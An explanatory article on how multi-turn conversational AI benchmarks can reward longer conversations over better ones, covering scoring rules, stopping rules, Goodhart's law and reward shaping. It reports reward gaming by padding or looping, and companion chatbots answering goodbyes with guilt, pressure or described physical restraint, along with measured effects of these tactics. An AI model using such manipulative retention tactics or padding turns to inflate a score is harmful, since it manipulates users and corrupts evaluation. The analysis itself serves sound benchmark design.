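# Length gaming in conversational AI benchmarks: cumulative scores, per-turn averages and what each rewards

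## How multi-turn benchmarks turn a conversation into a score

Length gaming means raising a conversational AI system's test score by making the conversation longer without serving the user better. It is a problem for benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI systems, and especially for multi-turn benchmarks, which evaluate a whole exchange between a user and a system instead of one question and one answer. A multi-turn benchmark reduces many replies to one number. Whether a longer conversation raises that number depends on how the benchmark calculates it and on who decides when the conversation ends.

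Benchmarks measure a conversation's length in turns, but they don't all count turns the same way. *SKG-Eval* (2026), a method for scoring dialogues automatically, defines a turn as a user's prompt together with the system's response. It gives each turn a score between 0 and 1 and the whole session a summary score on the same scale. *MT-Bench-101* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports 4,208 turns in its 1,388 dialogues, or about three per dialogue. *UniDial-EvalKit* (2026), a toolkit that runs many such benchmarks through one pipeline, lists the same 1,388 dialogues at 6.06 turns each, exactly twice as many, presumably because it counts the user's message and the assistant's message separately. When a conversation's total score is divided by its number of turns, the second way of counting gives half the average for the same conversation.

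### One test conversation from start to finish

*ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) tests how well assistants use software tools on a user's behalf. Each of its 2,620 problems starts from a scenario. In one, the user has heard that a big game is coming up and wants to know when. The scenario includes four facts that the opening message leaves out (NBA, Los Angeles, Lakers, October) and gives the assistant 48 tool functions from a basketball data service, a web search service and a geographic database.

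The opening message comes with the scenario. After that, a user simulator, which is a language model instructed to play the user, writes the user's messages. The tested model can call a tool, send the user a message, or declare the request finished and give its answer. If it asks which sport the user means, the simulator replies with the relevant hidden facts and withholds the rest. When the tested model declares the request finished, the simulator writes a follow-up question based on the conversation so far, and later a second one. The conversation ends after three requests. The condition that ends a test conversation is called the stopping rule.

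Simulated users also make mistakes. In a separate trial of 1,272 simulated user messages, an automatic checker flagged 42.7% for faults such as repetition or ignoring what the assistant had just said, and another model call rewrote nearly all of those. The rewrites helped, but human annotators preferred them to the originals in only 76 of 120 pairs.

Finally, a judge, either a person or a model, assigns the scores. In ToolTurns, the judge is a language model that reads each request with its messages, tool results and answer, then returns a pass or a fail. Gholami and colleagues compared these verdicts with human ones and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.68. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

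The best model tested, Claude Opus 4.8, passed 69.6% of requests but passed all three requests in only 39.8% of conversations. Both figures come from the same transcripts and verdicts, so the 30-point difference is due entirely to how the verdicts are combined.

### Five ways to combine the turns

Suppose a judge scores each turn of a four-turn conversation out of 10 and gives 6, 9, 5 and 8. We write the scores of an n-turn conversation, in order, as s₁, s₂, …, sₙ.

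| Rule | Formula | Result for 6, 9, 5, 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ | 28 |
| Mean | (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n | 7 |
| Minimum | min(s₁, …, sₙ) | 5 |
| Maximum | max(s₁, …, sₙ) | 9 |
| Final state only | sₙ | 8 |

A cumulative score, the sum of the scores for each turn, is the natural way to measure a conversation's worth if every turn does the user some good. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on multi-turn interaction, expresses the general objective of a conversational system as the total value of the turns in a conversation, averaged over the conversations the system produces. With a cumulative score, any extra turn with a positive score raises the result. EPM-Q, the score of a recent empathy benchmark, combines such totals with per-turn averages.

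Benchmarks usually use the mean, or per-turn average, when the replies matter about equally. *APTNESS* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to score every reply in a set of emotional conversations from 1 to 7 for empathy and other qualities, then averaged the scores over each conversation.

Bai and colleagues instead use the lowest turn score as the score for the whole conversation. They argue that in a closely connected conversation, one failed reply can spoil the rest. They were also concerned about imitation, because MT-Bench-101 shows the tested model a prewritten history containing good answers (the "golden context"), and a model can do better on later turns just by picking up their style. When they tested one small model on two tasks, its scores rose from turn to turn with the golden context but gradually fell when it had to build on its own replies. With the minimum, imitating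 good answers on later turns can't raise the overall score.

There is some evidence that people judge conversations this way too. Five experts rated 100 of the dialogues as wholes, and the automatic scores agreed with theirs 87% of the time when each dialogue received its lowest turn score, but 75% when it received the mean. The experts agreed with one another 80% of the time. The sample is small, and MT-Bench-101 consists of tasks with a right way to respond, so the result may not carry over to other kinds of conversation, such as a long one with someone who is grieving, where a clumsy sentence early on may not matter much by the end.

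UniDial-EvalKit offers the maximum as an option, which scores a system by its best turn. Extra turns can never lower a maximum or raise a minimum.

"Final state only" covers two practices. In the first, shown in the table, a judge scores only the last response. In the second, the benchmark scores only the outcome of the conversation. τ-bench, for example, has a simulated customer deal with a retail or airline agent, then checks whether the database ends up in the correct state, without scoring any turn.

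The choice of aggregation rule can change the gap between two models' scores. UniDial-EvalKit rescored the same models under different rules on Multi-IF, a multi-turn, multilingual benchmark of instruction-following. A Multi-IF turn can carry several instructions, so the rules must specify how to combine scores within a turn and then across the turns of a conversation. Taking the minimum at both steps gave GPT-5.4 a score of 55.44% and GLM-5 a score of 7.13%, a gap of about 48 points. Taking the maximum at both steps gave them 100% and 95.05%, a gap of about 5 points.

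The order of the models changed much less than the scores did, and the developers describe the rankings as relatively stable, with local swaps. For example, the top two models trade places. GPT-5.4 leads Gemma-4-31B by 75.46 to 74.95 under the toolkit's standard setting (mean within the turn, minimum across turns), but Gemma leads by 55.83 to 55.44 under the double minimum. Gaps of about half a point are too small to mean much. In ToolTurns, too, the success rates for single requests and for whole conversations rank nine models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.97.

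Scoring rules can affect rankings as well as scores. In ToolTurns, every model faced exactly three requests and could not earn a fourth, so the rule for combining scores had little chance to reorder the models. Changing what the judge rated did reorder them. When Gholami and colleagues had the judge rate the quality of the dialogue, using criteria such as consistency, relevance and economy, rather than whether the user got an answer, the correlation with task success fell to 0.23. GPT-5.4-mini ranked first on quality and second-worst on success.

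### Averaging within a conversation and across conversations

A benchmark contains many conversations, so it also has to average scores across them. It can average the turns within each conversation and then average those results, or it can pool all the turns and average once. Suppose one conversation has two turns, both scored 9, and another has eight turns, all scored 5. The first method averages 9 and 5 to get 7. The second divides the total of 58 by ten turns to get 5.8.

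Pooling weights each conversation in proportion to its length, while the two-step method weights all conversations equally. UniDial-EvalKit supports both, and "the average score per turn" in a paper may refer to either.

Hu and colleagues give an equation for the two-step method, which averages over the turns in each dialogue and then over dialogues. Pooling would give the same scores on their two test sets, because they report the sets separately and all dialogues within a set are the same length. One set has 30 dialogues of four turns and the other has 10 dialogues of twelve. If the sets were merged, the short dialogues would make up three quarters of the score under the two-step method and half of it under pooling.

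### Who decides how long the conversation lasts

In the simplest multi-turn benchmarks, the designers write the conversation in advance, so the number of turns is fixed. Li and colleagues call this static evaluation. The tested model replies to a stored conversation history, and the next user message is the same whatever the model's reply was. In MT-Bench-101, which works this way, a model can write longer replies but cannot add a fourth turn to a three-turn script.

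In interactive evaluation, by contrast, the model's reply changes what comes next. For example, a clarifying question brings out a missing detail, and advice brings a new objection. The model may therefore also affect the number of turns, to an extent that depends on the stopping rule.

ToolTurns fixes the number of requests at three, but the model has some control over the number of turns because it can ask the user questions before answering a request. These extra turns add no points by themselves, since the judge passes or fails each request as a whole. If the benchmark scored every turn of the same conversations, the extra turns could affect the score directly.

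Many simulators can end the conversation themselves. In *From Myopic Selection to Long-Horizon Awareness* (2026), a language model plays an online shopper and is told to stop once it has what it came for or once the customer-service agent says it can't take the request any further. Under that rule, an agent that hands out information in pieces gets a longer conversation than one that answers everything at once, even if it never tries to keep the shopper from leaving.

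Designers usually put limits on the rule that ends a conversation. *DischargeBench* (2026), which tests models that explain hospital discharge instructions to simulated patients, uses a supervising program to detect when a session has reached a natural end. The program ignores signs of an ending until the history holds ten turns, so that sessions don't close right after the greetings. Sessions can last at most 100 turns, and the program can also halt one if serious faults persist after retries. Sessions that reach the 100-turn limit or are halted for faults count as erroneous, so a model gets no credit for prolonging a session to the limit.

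All this assumes that the simulated user ends the conversation when a person would, which is not a safe assumption. *ARGUS* (2026), a framework for building more reliable simulated users, includes a checklist of mechanical faults. One is a simulated user that says goodbye but omits the marker that tells the software to stop, or formats it incorrectly. Another is a simulated user that keeps repeating the same phrase. Either fault can keep a finished conversation going. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) compares the simulator's decisions to stop with those of nine people who read logged conversations in the role of the user. If a simulator keeps replying politely when a person would have stopped, the model being tested controls the conversation's length.

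Length gaming therefore requires both a score that rises with the number of turns and a tested model that can influence that number. A score summed over a fixed script meets only the first condition. It may be a crude measure, but a model can't raise it by prolonging the conversation.

### Goodhart's law, and why nobody has to cheat

The general principle behind this is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in a 1975 article on monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. The popular wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

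Length gaming can occur without anyone cheating. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways the link between a measure and a goal can fail. Only the adversarial kind depends on another agent with its own goals. The regressional and extremal kinds require only selection. In the regressional kind, the measure equals the goal plus some noise, so selecting the highest scores favors high noise as well as high quality. In the extremal kind, selection pushes into a range where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. In the causal kind, an intervention changes that relationship.

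*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses answer length to illustrate the causal kind. In its example, longer answers tend to be better because informative answers tend to be long. A reward model, which is trained to predict which answers people will prefer, may learn to treat length itself as a sign of quality. Choosing answers by the model's score would then make them longer without making them better.

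The same can happen with whole conversations. Suppose a company trains twenty versions of an assistant and keeps the one with the highest cumulative score. The versions differ in how good their replies are and, by accident, in how often they end a reply with another question. The winning version is likely to be above average in both respects, and the company can't tell from the total alone how much of that version's lead came from the questions.

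## Why a running total rewards longer conversations

Adding a turn to an n-turn conversation changes its cumulative score from S to S + sₙ₊₁, so the total rises whenever the new turn scores above zero. This holds regardless of how good the earlier turns were or whether the user still needed anything. If a judge scores turns from 0 to 5, no turn can lower the total, and only a turn scored 0 fails to raise it.

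For example, model A might solve a user's problem in 8 turns that each score 3.0 on that scale, for a total of 24, while model B solves the same problem in 20 turns that each score 1.5, for a total of 30. B ranks first, even though its user needed more turns and got worse replies on the way to the same solution. B's total equals A's at turn 16 and exceeds it from turn 17 on. In general, the longer conversation gets the higher total if its advantage in length (here 2.5 to 1) is larger than its disadvantage in score per turn (here 2 to 1).

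Model A could retake the lead without getting any better. If it solved the problem and then asked whether the user needed anything else, and the judge gave one point for each polite exchange that followed, seven exchanges would bring A's total to 31.

### Where the scale puts zero

A running total rewards continuing a conversation when a typical turn scores above zero and stopping when it scores below zero, so the incentive depends on where the designers put zero. Subtracting a constant c from every turn score lowers the total of an n-turn conversation by cn. This doesn't change the ranking if all conversations have the same length, but if lengths differ, longer conversations lose more.

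The table shows the same conversations on three scales. Model C gives one worthless reply and ends the conversation.

| Scale | A (8 turns) | B (20 turns) | C (1 turn) | Highest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 24 | 30 | 0 | B |
| −2.5 to 2.5 | 4 | −20 | −2.5 | A |
| −5 to 0 | −16 | −70 | −5 | C |

A running total rewards continuing when every score is positive and giving up at once when every score is negative. The centered scale happens to put A first, as does subtracting any c between 0.5 and about 3.4, but centering doesn't always remove the reward for length. On an easy test where even a filler turn scores 3 out of 5, each one still adds half a point to the total after 2.5 is subtracted.

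Researchers ran into the same problem in imitation learning, where a program called an agent learns a task from an expert's demonstrations. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) call it reward bias in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*. In the methods they studied, a classifier estimates the probability D that a step came from the expert rather than the agent, and the agent earns more for steps with a higher D. One common reward formula is −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and another is log D, which is never positive. With either formula, the agent usually earns nothing after the task ends.

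In Kostrikov and colleagues' example, an expert moves from position 1 to position 2 and then to the goal, while a looping agent goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, and to 2 again before reaching the goal. The positive formula gives a reward of about 0.3 for moving from 1 to 2, 0.477 for reaching the goal, and roughly zero for stepping back, which the expert never does. If each step's reward counts 1% less than the previous step's, the expert's route earns about 0.77 and the loop about 1.06. The loop earns more because stepping back lets the agent collect the 0.3 reward twice.

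The bias can raise an agent's score even when the classifier has learned nothing. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed an untrained classifier's output at 0.5, so that every step earned the same positive reward, and trained an agent on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Without any demonstrations, the agent reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than an agent trained to copy the expert directly. Staying upright is part of the task in Hopper, so a reward for lasting longer helped. On simulated robot-arm tasks, where every extra step counts against the agent, the positive reward formula failed completely, even with 600 demonstrations. Like the untrained classifier, a conversation judge that gave every turn a 3 would reward only length. Its totals would still look sensible on any test where better systems happen to have longer conversations.

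Kostrikov and colleagues also describe the opposite bias. Another method's formula allows rewards of either sign, but early in training the classifier easily recognizes the agent's clumsy steps, so most rewards are negative. Agents then commonly learn to end the task early instead of imitating the expert. Kostrikov and colleagues propose learning a value for the state after the end instead of assuming it is zero. A cumulative conversation score also sets that value to zero. The time a user gets back when the conversation ends is worth nothing, so a pleasantry worth one point counts for more than letting the user go.

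Both directions also appear when developers train language models to reason by rewarding each step of a solution. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) warns that such rewards can let a model earn an excessively high total reward by repeating unnecessary steps. One of its remedies, called Clip, subtracts a threshold from each step's reward and caps the result at zero, so an extra step can't add anything. *Stop Summation* (2025) reports the opposite failure, in which a baseline adjustment penalized answers with more steps more heavily and the model eventually learned to write a single step with an enormous number of tokens (the word fragments that language models process).

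*Cliff* (2026) turns this arithmetic into two conditions for training in which a wrong solution can earn partial credit for the part before its first mistake, which creates a reason to lengthen that part. First, a correct solution is sure to earn more than a wrong one if partial credit per token, as a fraction of full credit, is smaller than the length of a correct solution divided by the maximum length. Correct solutions were about 0.3 times the maximum length, so the fraction must stay below 0.3. This is the comparison between models A and B with a limit on how long B can talk. Second, lengthening a wrong solution can't increase its total credit if its credit per token, after subtracting a baseline, is zero or less. Meeting this condition would have required a very small fraction, and the main experiments set it to zero.

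### When each score measures a change

The argument has an important exception. Suppose the judge rates the state of the user's problem after each turn, from 0 (no progress) to 10 (solved), and the turn's score is the change since the previous turn. If Φ₀ is the state at the start and Φₙ the state after turn n, the total is

(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + … + (Φₙ − Φₙ₋₁) = Φₙ − Φ₀.

When each turn is scored by how much it changes the state, the total equals the end state minus the start state, because every state in between is added once and subtracted once (a telescoping sum). A padding turn, which leaves the problem as it was, scores 0. A turn that sets the user back 3 points and another that recovers them cancel out.

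Models A and B both take the problem from 0 to 10, so both now score 10. B's 12 additional turns no longer raise its score, but they don't lower it, so a benchmark meant to reward speed has to measure it separately.

The same cancellation underlies a well-known result in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. Learning can be very slow if the only reward comes at a distant goal, so designers often add bonuses along the way, a practice called reward shaping. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proposed a bonus of F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for moving from state s to state s′. The potential Φ measures how promising a state is, and the discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count less. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) states their theorem that this bonus leaves the set of best strategies unchanged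 and, without further assumptions about the task, is essentially the only kind of bonus based on moves between states that does.

The proof uses the telescoping sum with discounting. Over T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), regardless of the agent's route between the first and last states. Individual steps around a loop can still earn positive bonuses, as Bahrpeyma points out, but no agent can raise its overall return by looping.

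The theorem also requires the potential to be zero when a task ends. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each bonus adds a potential that the next step subtracts, but no step follows the last one, so its potential would never be subtracted. A benchmark doesn't need this condition. It should measure the final state of the user's problem, so only the intermediate potentials need to cancel.

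#### How the cancellation breaks

The cancellation depends on counting setbacks in full. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested what happens when setbacks aren't counted. They trained agents to cross small grid mazes and gave some of them a bonus for every move closer to the goal, with no deduction for moving away. Around any loop, movement toward the goal equals movement away from it, so without the deduction an agent is rewarded for half of its movement. None of the 20 runs with this bonus learned the task, while 19 of 20 comparable runs without any bonus did.

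The failed agents went in circles in nearly every test episode. In training episodes that ran out of time, agents collected 11.0 to 11.5 points in bonuses, compared with 2.05 to 2.50 for a telescoping bonus based on the same distances. Ng, Harada and Russell had illustrated the problem with an agent learning to ride a bicycle, which can earn a progress bonus by riding in circles instead of reaching its destination.

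Suppose a judge adds points whenever a user's mood improves but subtracts nothing when it drops. If the mood goes 5, 3, 5, 3, 5, the user ends where they started, but the total is 4. A system could keep raising its score for as long as the conversation lasts by repeatedly upsetting and consoling the user.

Unequal weights also prevent the bonuses from cancelling completely. Khabibullaev and Dandekar calculate what remains if the bonus includes the discount factor but the total does not. With their potentials, the remainder grows in proportion to the number of steps. It reaches about 3.2 points for an agent that spends all 324 permitted steps at its starting distance from the goal, compared with about 0.1 for a successful run of 20 steps. In one setting, 3 of 10 runs never learned, and their timed-out episodes collected more undiscounted reward than episodes that reached the goal. The remainder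 may not be the cause, because 2 of 10 runs still failed after the experimenters reversed its sign. The calculation does not depend on what caused the failures, and a benchmark that gave later turns more weight than earlier ones would have a similar remainder.

The total also depends on what the judge rates. If it rates states, an error in the middle of the conversation cancels out of the total. If it rates how much each turn helped, its ratings may not add up to the overall change. A judge that overrates each turn by 0.2 points would add 1.6 points to A's total and 4 points to B's, on a problem worth 10.

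There is some evidence that rewarding the change in a score works in practice. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* proposes a second remedy, called Delta, which rewards the difference between the scores of adjacent steps. The return from any step onward depends only on that step's score and the correctness of the final answer, so later steps can't inflate it. In dialogue, *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (2025) found that models tended to prolong conversations when they were rewarded for the accuracy of their beliefs about the user, but not when they were rewarded for the change in accuracy.

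Scoring a conversation by incremental changes doesn't necessarily keep it short, and it shouldn't if the extra turns help. *MICA* (2026), a training method for emotional-support dialogue, rewards incremental changes in distance. This reward outperformed the alternative on three benchmarks, including EMPA, the empathy benchmark that produces EPM-Q. As training put more weight on turn-level credit, conversations on EMPA took more turns. We can't tell from that alone whether the added turns were padding.

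#### Why the state needs a ceiling

Any cumulative score can be written as a change in state if the state is defined as the running total. The sum of the changes then telescopes to the final total minus the initial one, which is 30 for model B and would be 60 if B continued at the same rate for another 20 turns. Writing scores as differences therefore doesn't stop longer conversations from scoring more unless the state has a maximum.

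A scale that ends at "solved" has a natural ceiling, because a problem can't be more than solved. A running total of the support a user has received, or of the topics covered, has no ceiling, so each additional turn can raise the score however long the conversation has gone on. A ceiling that is far too high isn't much better. If users are satisfied at 10 and the scale runs to 100, a system can still gain 90 points after it should have stopped.

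### Which kind of Goodhart failure this is

Training a model to maximize the total most closely matches the "normal cobra effect" among Manheim and Garrabrant's subtypes. The name comes from a possibly untrue story about colonial India, where the authorities paid for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect the money. In the formal version, a regulator rewards an agent according to a metric that depends on both the regulator's goal and another factor, which the regulator overlooked or which had always been constant. The agent raises the metric by changing that other factor.

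A conversation benchmark's total score is meant to reflect how well the model helps the user, but it also depends on the number of turns. A sum can work well with fixed scripts, but if a designer applies the same formula to live conversations, the number of turns can vary. Manheim and Garrabrant class cobra effects as adversarial, but a model can cause one without hostile intent if its training rewards a higher total.

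If the developer only picks the highest-scoring model from several, nobody is changing the number of turns to raise the score, and length is instead what Manheim and Garrabrant call an "ignored additional cause". If length varies more or less at random among the candidates, it adds noise and makes the regressional failure worse. The failure is extremal if selection pushes conversations to unusual lengths. For example, longer conversations might help users more up to turn 8, because users have time to explain themselves, while turns 8 to 20 might be mostly repetition.

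Fixing the number of turns would remove this cause in either case, but the judge's scores would still be noisy. Manheim and Garrabrant argue that selecting on any inexact measure produces some regressional failure.

### When lasting longer is the ability being tested

Some benchmarks sum over turns on purpose. *One Battle After Another* (Jia, Shen and colleagues, 2025) introduces EvolIF, which tests how long a model can keep following instructions as they pile up and change. Across 150 dialogues, a simulated user adds, changes and drops requirements, such as a word limit, a file format or an exact keyword count. The user also switches topics and later returns to old ones. Fixed rules check nine of the twelve groups of requirements, and a language model judges the other three.

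Four of the metrics measure what Jia and colleagues call endurance. Robustness is a per-turn average, calculated within each dialogue and then across dialogues. The table gives the results for GPT-5, the best of the ten models tested, and Llama-4-Maverick, which was near the bottom.

| Measure | What it counts | GPT-5 | Llama-4-Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endurance: length | All turns before the dialogue ends | 19.32 | 8.10 |
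| Endurance: accuracy | Share of requirements met, summed over turns | 17.11 | 5.21 |
| Endurance: success | Turns that meet every requirement | 14.09 | 3.90 |
| Endurance: longest streak | Consecutive turns that meet every requirement | 8.80 | 2.76 |
| Robustness | Average share of turns that meet every requirement | 66.40% | 39.37% |

The stopping rule separates these sums from model B's total. The simulated user starts with three points of patience. Each turn that misses a requirement removes a point, and each fully successful turn restores all three. The dialogue ends when patience reaches zero, after three failures in a row. A model that stalls or chats gets three turns and no successes, so a model can prolong the conversation only by doing what the user asks.

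Dialogue length therefore rises steeply with ability. If every turn succeeded independently with the same probability, a dialogue would last 14 turns on average at a success rate of 50%, about 24 at 60% and about 51 at 70%. Real dialogues were shorter, partly because failures clustered. GPT-5 met every requirement on 73% of its turns, but its dialogues averaged only 19 turns. After a failed turn, it succeeded on the next one only 29% of the time.

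In Jia and colleagues' results, ranking the ten models by dialogue length gives the same order as ranking them by robustness, so there is no sign of the conflict between models A and B. The sums do make the differences between models larger, though. GPT-5 had 3.6 times as many fully successful turns as Llama-4-Maverick, but only 1.7 times the robustness.

*Cliff* makes a similar distinction for reasoning. Lengthening the valid part of a solution is hacking only if the addition is padding or repetition, and the judge has to tell the difference. EvolIF makes that easier by giving the model a new task with checkable requirements on every turn. Someone talking about a bereavement doesn't provide such requirements, so a judge has much less evidence for deciding whether the fifteenth turn was worthwhile.

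Even an earned total can let a weak model outscore a strong one. A model that repeatedly fails twice and then succeeds once never exhausts its patience allowance. After 60 turns, it would have a robustness of 33% and 20 fully successful turns, more than GPT-5's average of 14. Its longest streak would be one turn, so the longest streak is worth reporting alongside the totals.

The user's patience also affects the results. When Jia and colleagues ended dialogues at the first failure, GPT-5 led Llama-4-Maverick by 5.01 points on the accuracy sum. With three points of patience, it led by 11.90. Grok-4-Fast dropped from fourth place to sixth as patience increased, because it was worse than its closest rivals at recovering from a failure.

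The stopping rule affects even the per-turn average. Every dialogue that runs to its end finishes with three failed turns, so its success rate over N turns is at most (N − 3)/N, which is 50% for 6 turns and 85% for 20. Dividing by the number of turns therefore doesn't make robustness independent of length.

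## How systems have been led to prolong conversations

In 2016, Amazon launched the Alexa Prize, a yearly contest in which university teams build chatbots for users of its voice assistant. The teams' goal is a bot that can converse coherently and engagingly for 20 minutes and earn a rating of at least 4 out of 5, so they have a reason to make conversations longer as well as better. *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems* (Khatri, Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2018), the organizers' account of the first two contests, reports that turn counts spiked twice in 2017, when teams added games and quizzes to get higher ratings and longer conversations. Both times, the organizers told the teams to remove the games and quizzes, and they banned them in 2018.

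The organizers dealt with the teams directly, so their account is good evidence of intent. It is weaker evidence that the games were padding, because some users may have enjoyed a quiz more than the conversation it replaced, even if the contest wasn't meant to test quizzes.

Conversations got longer in 2018 without the games, averaging 12.6 turns by the end of the semifinals, up from 10.1 in 2017. Games may have inflated the 2017 figure, because one of that year's spikes came at the end of the semifinals. Khatri and colleagues point out that duration rose by 35–40% while the number of turns rose by 20–25%, and they conclude that the conversations had become more meaningful, with longer exchanges. But the same pattern would appear if the bots just talked for longer on each turn.

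A comparison within the same year is better evidence of improvement. During the 2018 finals period, the organizers sent some users to the 2017 winner, with updated data. Users rated all the 2018 finalists higher than it, the best of them by more than 5%.

The contest also produced a turn-by-turn measure that could encourage longer conversations. Annotators answered five yes-or-no questions about each reply in about 15,000 conversations, including whether the reply left a natural way to continue. The organizers' example was a reply that asks the user a question. Asking questions is often polite in casual conversation, but a bot that chose its replies by this measure would gain from asking one every time, even when the user had finished.

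### Turn counts as a design goal

Microsoft's XiaoIce, a social chatbot launched in China in 2014, had conversation length as an explicit goal. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2018) proposes measuring success by conversation-turns per session (CPS), the average number of turns in a session. Its mathematical description of the chatbot uses expected CPS as the reward to maximize, so each turn adds 1 to a running total, whatever it contains. In practice, its developers built XiaoIce by trial and error.

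XiaoIce's average conversation-turns per session (CPS) rose from 5 for the first generation to 23 for the fourth, released in 2016, and was still 23 for the sixth in 2018. Conversations between people averaged 9 turns in the developers' user study. Each generation of XiaoIce combined several new features, so we can't tell from these figures which ones lengthened conversations. The figures also don't measure whether users benefited.

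Zhou and colleagues note that a chatbot could game CPS by prolonging the current conversation with bland replies such as "I don't understand, what do you mean?", but argue that few people will keep returning to a bot that talks like this. They therefore average CPS over a long period, typically one to six months, and count active users. They accept that useful skills, such as giving a weather forecast, can reduce CPS in the short term by getting a task done quickly.

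Averaging over months is a limited safeguard, because people who stop using the chatbot no longer have sessions to count. Suppose 100 users each have one ten-turn session a day. The chatbot then starts asking pointless questions, which drives half of them away and lengthens the others' sessions to 15 turns. Average CPS rises from 10 to 15, and only the count of active users shows the loss. XiaoIce's active users did increase, from 150 million in the fourth generation to 660 million in the sixth, although it also launched in new countries during that time.

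*From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018), an overview of social chatbots that uses XiaoIce as a case study, treats high CPS and long sessions as evidence of the chatbot's value in users' daily lives. The longest session it lists lasted 7,151 turns over 29 hours and 33 minutes. Zhou and colleagues list the same session but add that, although they were trying to maximize conversation length, they set a 30-minute limit on sessions to protect users' health.

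*Neural Generation Meets Real People* (2020), which describes a later Alexa Prize bot from Stanford, reports that user ratings rose with the number of turns up to a point and then fell. One explanation it offers is that the bot had limited content, so users lost interest once the novelty wore off. It also cites an earlier analysis that found a positive correlation between conversation length and ratings across all the contest's bots. Neither result shows whether extra turns improve a conversation, because people who already like a bot tend to talk to it for longer.

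### Do longer conversations bring users back?

Experiments by Chai Research, which runs a companion chatbot app, partly test Zhou and colleagues' argument that padding eventually drives users away. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Irvine, Boubert and colleagues trained a reward model on users' behavior. The simplest version counted a reply as engaging if the user sent another message after it. The chatbot then generated several candidate replies, usually four, and the app sent the one the reward model scored highest.

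Irvine and colleagues didn't retrain the chatbot, so selection alone made conversations longer. Choosing from eight candidates instead of four lengthened conversations by a further 6.9%, and choosing from sixteen by 13.6%.

In a 30-day experiment, separate groups of new users talked to chatbots with different reward models. Some reward models predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, and others predicted whether the user would accept the reply without pressing the button for a new one. The table compares each group with users whose chatbot had no reward model.

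| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users retained at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't request another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Of the three, predicting continuation lengthened conversations the most but improved retention the least, so a developer who chose by conversation length would have picked the worst one for retention. The retention figures each have a reported error of about 4.5 percentage points, so the 12.6-point gap between the first two rows is fairly large, though not overwhelming.

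All three reward models improved retention compared with having none, so the experiment gives no sign that the extra turns drove users away. Users also requested replacement replies 8.7% less often with the reward model that predicted continuation, so by that measure the replies were no worse. However, Irvine and colleagues measured what users did, which can't show whether a reply was more interesting or made it awkward to stop. Retention is also a limited measure of benefit, because people can keep returning to an app that does them little good.

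Conversation length also depends on factors unrelated to what a chatbot writes, such as how quickly it replies. Adding one second of delay shortened conversations by about 3%, and adding two seconds by about 6%.

### When the user says goodbye

An extra turn is most clearly unwanted when the user has already tried to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six companion apps respond to a goodbye. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, then the researchers sent a farewell from a prepared list and recorded the app's reply. They repeated this 200 times per app, and two people classified the replies.

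Five of the apps gave emotionally manipulative replies, in 37.4% of their conversations overall. PolyBuzz had the highest rate, at 59%, and Chai the lowest, at 13.5%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies made the user feel guilty, demanded an answer, hinted at something the user would miss, or described physically holding the user back. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellness and belongs to a public benefit corporation, gave no manipulative replies.

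De Freitas and colleagues attribute the difference to design intent, since longer use brings the commercial apps more revenue. Their audit is good evidence of how often these replies occurred in short simulated conversations, but much weaker evidence of why. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, they talked to popular characters chosen at random. The audit can't show whether a character grabs the user's arm because of a developer's instruction, a reward for longer conversations or the conventions of romantic fiction.

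Some extra turns after a goodbye may also be welcome. In one conversation that Zhou and colleagues present as a success, a user who is tired of waiting for a late train says good night in the first message. XiaoIce replies that it isn't sleepy yet, and the conversation goes on for more than 30 turns. The user admits she isn't sleepy either, says she is glad XiaoIce is there, and talks about love and loneliness. Counting every turn after the first farewell as padding would include all of these turns.

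De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect of such replies in an experiment with 1,161 people. Each talked to a GPT-4-based companion for 15 minutes, sent a goodbye as instructed, and received either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative replies. They could then leave or keep talking for up to ten more minutes. A separate group of 1,137 people read a similar exchange from an imaginary app and rated, on a 100-point scale, how likely they would be to stop using the app.

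| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent, on average | Intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 45.6 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 43.0 |
| Physical restraint | 1.59 | 73.8 |
| Pressure to answer | 1.46 | 60.2 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 47.9 |
| Claim to need the user | 0.93 | 70.0 |

All five manipulative replies prolonged the conversation, and because assignment was random, it is reasonable to conclude that the replies caused the difference. If a benchmark gave one point per turn, withholding "one more thing" would add about 3.4 points more than a polite farewell.

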